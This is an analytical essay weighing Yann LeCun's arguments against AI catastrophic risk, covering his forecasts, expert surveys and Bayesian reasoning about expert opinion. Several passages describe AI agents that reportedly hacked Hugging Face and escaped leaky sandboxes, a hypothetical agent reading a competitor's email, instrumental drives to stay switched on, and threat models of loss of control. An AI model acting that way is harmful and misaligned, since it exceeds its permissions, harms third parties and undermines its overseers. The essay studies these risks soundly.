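LeCun wants to replace large language models with *world models*, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to choose actions. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes results for an early version called V-JEPA 2. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the researchers collected no data from those robots. This is good evidence that the method learns efficiently, but picking up objects is far from human intelligence.

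LeCun thinks the rest of the industry is trying to build human-level AI the wrong way, and his company is trying to build it the right way, whereas Richard Smalley said nobody could build the machine people feared. LeCun's argument about language models is therefore a reason to expect human-level AI later or in another form. In the long run, his reassurance depends on his other claims.

One sceptical argument is that machines have no innate drive to dominate. People and chimpanzees compete for status because evolution made them social animals, the argument goes, and a machine would want power only if somebody gave it that desire. Yutaka Matsuo made a similar argument in Japan. It works well against films in which a computer becomes conscious and hates people, but less well against *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched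 on, whatever their main goal is. For example, a program told to win a contract could work out that reading a competitor's email would help, even if it had no desire for power.

LeCun also claims that engineers can give machines safe objectives. He wants each system to check its planned actions against limits it cannot override, and he expects engineers to improve those limits gradually, as they did aircraft safety. But this describes the machines he hopes to build. The Lifeboat Foundation's notes on one of his podcast interviews list "LLMs are intrinsically unsafe" among the topics. If companies give language models more power before his alternative is ready, his view of their safety is not very reassuring.

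His remaining claim is that bad system design, such as leaky sandboxes, caused the recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini.

| Claim | Expertise it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will not reach human-level intelligence | Machine learning | Language models doing things he said they could not |
| Machines have no innate drive to dominate | The study of model behaviour | Models seeking control when nobody has asked them to |
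| Engineers can give machines safe objectives | Machine learning, security, safety engineering | Models getting round limits that engineers had designed well |
| Bad design caused the recent incidents | Security, and knowledge of how companies behave | Agents escaping from well-built sandboxes |

LeCun is one of the world's leading experts on the subject in the top row. He also knows much more than most people about the subjects in the other rows, but his Turing Award is not evidence that he is right about sandboxes. *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun* (Edwards, 2026) reports in its headline that he thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doesn't understand cybersecurity. That may be true, but LeCun is not a security specialist either.

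His explanation of the Hugging Face hack also weakens his claim about drives. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, they broke into another company without any wish to dominate it. Software can apparently do serious damage by carrying out its instructions too effectively, which is roughly what people who worry about instrumental convergence expect.

Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher shares LeCun's low opinion of the laboratories' security, but considers it one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". They agree about the sandboxes but disagree about the danger because LeCun says the companies could prevent such incidents, while the researcher doubts that they will. Deciding between them requires predicting how companies behave when they are in a hurry, which is the same kind of prediction as Cherwell's guess about German spending.

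### Sceptics who do not need language models to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate a different sceptical argument, which they first made in an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". Both are computer scientists, but their argument is mostly about how technologies spread through society:

1. Researchers invent a better method.
2. Companies turn it into products that work reliably.
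3. People and organisations start using the products.
4. Organisations rearrange their work around them.

Putting an invention to use usually takes much longer than inventing it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned whole factories around electricity, decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to find faults and to limit what each system may do, much as a bank limits the payments that one employee can approve.

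Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, do not claim that AI will be boring or that progress will stop. They warn that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the argument. It could still be right if LeCun is wrong about language models, which makes it more useful to a government than another prediction that those models will stall.

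Economists and historians of technology are better placed than machine-learning researchers to judge how quickly AI will spread through the economy. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models have improved very quickly, yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effects on economic output or employment. But people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, much more than slow adoption would suggest.

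The argument also has a gap, because slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnosis system, and not from attacks. OpenAI's agents could hack Hugging Face without Hugging Face adopting them first. AI companies are also the organisations best able to rearrange their work around AI. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of such companies write that the leading ones believe they could be close to automating AI research.

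### What LeCun predicted

LeCun has made enough public forecasts to compare them roughly with what happened. Several come from talks and interviews, where people speak less carefully than they write.

| When | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machines will do most of their learning from data that nobody has labelled | Right. Language models do most of their learning this way |
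| January 2022 | A model that learns from text will never know that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 |
| March 2023 | Small errors will pile up and ruin long answers | Mostly wrong |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will make a language model the centre of an AI system | Three years left, with no sign of it |
| After he left Meta | The industry will recognise the need for a new approach by early 2027 | A few months left. The leading companies still rely on language models |
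| May 2026 | AI will not cause the mass job losses that some company leaders predict | Right so far |

The argument about errors is the most interesting of these because LeCun gave a formula for it. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word and can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, a thousand-word answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, and it also applies to a machine that places carbon atoms without checking them. But a model can find and fix its mistakes, for example by running its code and reading the error message. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the longest tasks at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. Todd writes that most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours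 by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. A model that couldn't correct its mistakes would almost never complete tasks that long.

LeCun showed that a model that never corrects itself will fail at long tasks, but he seems to have underestimated how well models would learn to correct themselves. Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion had the same weakness.

Progress in mathematics also counts against his view. In December 2024, researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Systems built on language models can therefore reason well enough to discover new things.

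LeCun can still defend part of his claim. Language models should do best at mathematics and code, which are written in symbols, but human-level intelligence also includes learning to drive or clear a table. He could add that the companies no longer rely only on training bigger models on more text. Todd lists three other sources of progress: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; letting models work on a question for longer; and software that lets them use tools. LeCun was right that text alone would not be enough. But if every successful addition counts as a departure from language models, nobody can prove his forecast wrong.

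### He was in good company

Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and not by much. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

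Like most people, Todd underestimated how quickly AI would improve. He forecast that it would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027.

These results are less decisive than the number of forecasts suggests, because scores in mathematics, coding and long tasks all rose for much the same reasons, and anyone who missed the general trend would get them all wrong. The period is also short, and Todd chose what to include.

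AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. It grades the "loudest public predictions". By September it had settled five, and four were wrong because AI did less than forecast. One was Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Forecasts often get attention because they are extreme, so these are a poor sample of what experts believe, but they do show that people who expect a lot from AI also make mistakes.

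A government that wants better records could ask its advisers for dated probabilities now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that collects these every month from AI scientists, economists, company leaders and skilled forecasters. Todd's formal forecasts come from the same panel, so he could check them.

### Why being wrong about capability does not settle control

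Losing control of AI requires two things to happen:

risk = chance that AI becomes powerful enough × chance that people then fail to control it

Suppose a sceptic puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 5%, which makes the risk 0.5%. If AI improves so quickly that the first chance rises to 90%, the risk becomes 4.5%, nine times as high, even though the sceptic has not changed their mind about control.

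LeCun's failed forecasts matter because a feasibility argument lets people avoid the harder question of whether AI can be controlled. Once that argument fails, they have to answer that question. But his record on mathematics and coding is only weak evidence about the answer. A model can prove a theorem without having goals of its own, and it may do whatever its operators tell it. Someone who reasonably put the chance of losing control at one in a thousand could keep that estimate however many theorems models prove.

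Faster progress gives some reason to doubt LeCun's claim about safe objectives. He compares designing them to making aircraft safer, which engineers did over decades by learning from crashes. If AI systems improve greatly every few months, engineers will have less time to learn from each failure before the next system arrives. But they may also have powerful AI to help them, so faster progress could make the work harder or easier.

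### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI range from almost zero, like LeCun's, to 99%. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. A year of professional experience or a graduate course in machine learning was enough to qualify, so respondents were not necessarily eminent.

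Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

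The evidence for this is fairly weak. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and worried about the risks. They may have produced much of the correlation.

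Worry may also lead people to read about safety, instead of the other way round. Philosophy of religion has a similar problem, since people who find God plausible may be more likely to study it. Field ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked for their opinions again. Their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a warning from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, would probably have had more effect. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and people can't learn much about the subject from a few minutes of reading.

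Many respondents did not fall clearly on either side. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

None of this explains LeCun, who has argued with safety researchers in public for years and certainly knows what they believe.

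### Who answers surveys

About 10% of the people Field emailed replied. If 77% of those who replied are concerned, and we know nothing about the rest, the true share among all 1,090 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who already care about AI safety are probably more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about it, and people who think the subject is silly may delete the email.

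*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5%, though a minority who gave very high numbers raised the mean to 16.2%.

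Those researchers were among the 2,778 respondents to a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So LeCun's near-zero estimate is unusual, but many researchers think that catastrophe is unlikely.

The next survey in the series ran in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This survey produced the median date of 2054 for a Millennium-level problem. The researchers seem to have been very wrong about mathematics, which is much easier to define than catastrophe, so they should not expect governments to treat their 5% estimate as a measurement.

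More recent surveys ask different questions. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could want that because of cyberattacks or unemployment, without expecting extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual. But a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a very bad software failure might cost that much. The experts put five risks above 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

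### How far one dismissal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a danger is real after an expert has dismissed it:

chance that it is real = (R × A) ÷ (R × A + U × B)

R is the chance, before hearing the expert, that the danger is real, and U is the chance that it is not. A is how often the expert would dismiss a real danger, and B is how often they would dismiss an unreal one.

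It is easier to follow with a thousand invented dangers, of which 100 are real, so that the starting risk is 10%. Three experts each dismiss 90% of the unreal ones, but they differ in how many real ones they miss:

| Share of real dangers the expert dismisses | Real dangers dismissed | Unreal dangers dismissed | Risk after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 60% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
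| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

A dismissal from the expert who misses only 20% of real dangers lowers the minister's estimate of the risk by about three quarters. A dismissal from the one who misses 60% lowers it by less than a third. The last expert dismisses nearly every danger, real or not, so the minister learns nothing from another dismissal, even though 90% of this expert's dismissals are correct.

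Suppose the minister now consults a second expert, who also misses 60% of real dangers and who agrees with the first. If the two make their mistakes independently, the risk falls from 6.9% to 4.7%. If the second expert trusts the first and repeats the verdict, the risk stays at 6.9%. Most experts are somewhere in between. If the second follows the first 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, the risk falls only to 6.5%. A ministry that collects ten dismissals from people who all read the same article, or trained in the same laboratory, may have learned little more than it would from one.

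LeCun is hard to place in any one of the three rows. He was just as dismissive in 2026 as in 2023, although AI had become far more capable and had hacked a company in between. A sceptic who was sensitive to evidence might have become a little less sure, which suggests that he would probably dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. But he would also have stayed calm if he had been right all along. It would help to know what he would accept as a warning sign, because an expert who names one in advance is easier to test.

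His dismissal should probably lower a government's estimate of the risk somewhat, because he understands the technology and has had good reasons for some of his doubts. But a government that would fund safety research at a risk of 10% would almost certainly still fund it at 6.9%. It would also learn more by having specialists check his four claims than by counting his opinion again, because a person's fame adds very little evidence once specialists have properly examined the argument.

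### The same tests for Hinton and Bengio

Bayes' rule applies to warnings in the same way. Suppose an expert would warn about 80% of real dangers but also about 50% of unreal ones. A warning from this expert raises a risk of 10% to only 15%. The expert who dismisses 60% of real dangers and 90% of unreal ones warns about only 40% and 10% of them, so a warning from that expert would raise the same risk to 31%. This is a reason to pay attention to Bengio's change of mind in 2023, which was more informative than his repeated warnings since.

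Whether governments and companies will keep control of AI is only partly a technical question, so a Turing Award does not settle it in favour of Hinton and Bengio any more than LeCun. Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics adds less evidence than it seems to. He shared it in 2024 for work on neural networks from the 1980s that used ideas from statistical physics. The Nobel and Turing committees were judging much the same career, so counting both prizes mostly counts the same evidence twice. Newspapers now introduce him as a Nobel laureate when they report his views on extinction, which neither committee was judging.

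Hinton made a famous mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative website Townhall, that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains the mistake fairly well, since a hospital needs much more than a program that reads scans before it can do without radiologists. But Hinton's forecast was about employment, and it provides about as little evidence on whether people can control AI as LeCun's forecast about pushing a table.

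Bengio told Fortune that major risks from AI models could start to appear in five to ten years, a forecast nobody can check yet. He also said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a reasonable attitude, but a government can't tell from it which precautions are worth taking.

Others have issued similar warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports another warning, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. These people often know one another and read the same arguments, so their warnings overlap as much as dismissals from ten sceptics in one laboratory would.

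### Who gains from being believed

LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that worries a lot about AI. He has also said that the heads of AI companies have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). He is right about the company heads, at least when they predict what AI will be able to do.

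LeCun has a vested interest too. Smith (2025) reported that he was seeking money for AMI Labs at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched. The company has since raised over $1 billion, and it will be worth far more if language models turn out to be a dead end. But LeCun criticised language models while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on its own, so he probably did not form this opinion because of AMI Labs.

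It is less clear that the companies' leaders profit from talking about extinction. LeCun himself calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, Amodei and Sam Altman are warning people against their own commercial interest, which is normally a reason to take a warning more seriously. LeCun's explanation is that Amodei is "deluded", but that insult is not evidence. The warnings could still help these companies, for example by persuading governments to adopt rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

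Hinton no longer works for Google and has no obvious commercial interest in the answer. Bengio's LawZero started with $30 million and would find it harder to raise money if donors stopped worrying about AI. That sum is much smaller than LeCun's, but LawZero could depend on it just as much.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* earn their living from AI, and they asked the American government to support work on ways to slow it down. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. Some of them have seen models their companies have not released. That access makes them better informed than LeCun, Hinton or Bengio, but it also gives their employers close to a monopoly on the evidence, like the one Robert Kehoe had on evidence about lead.
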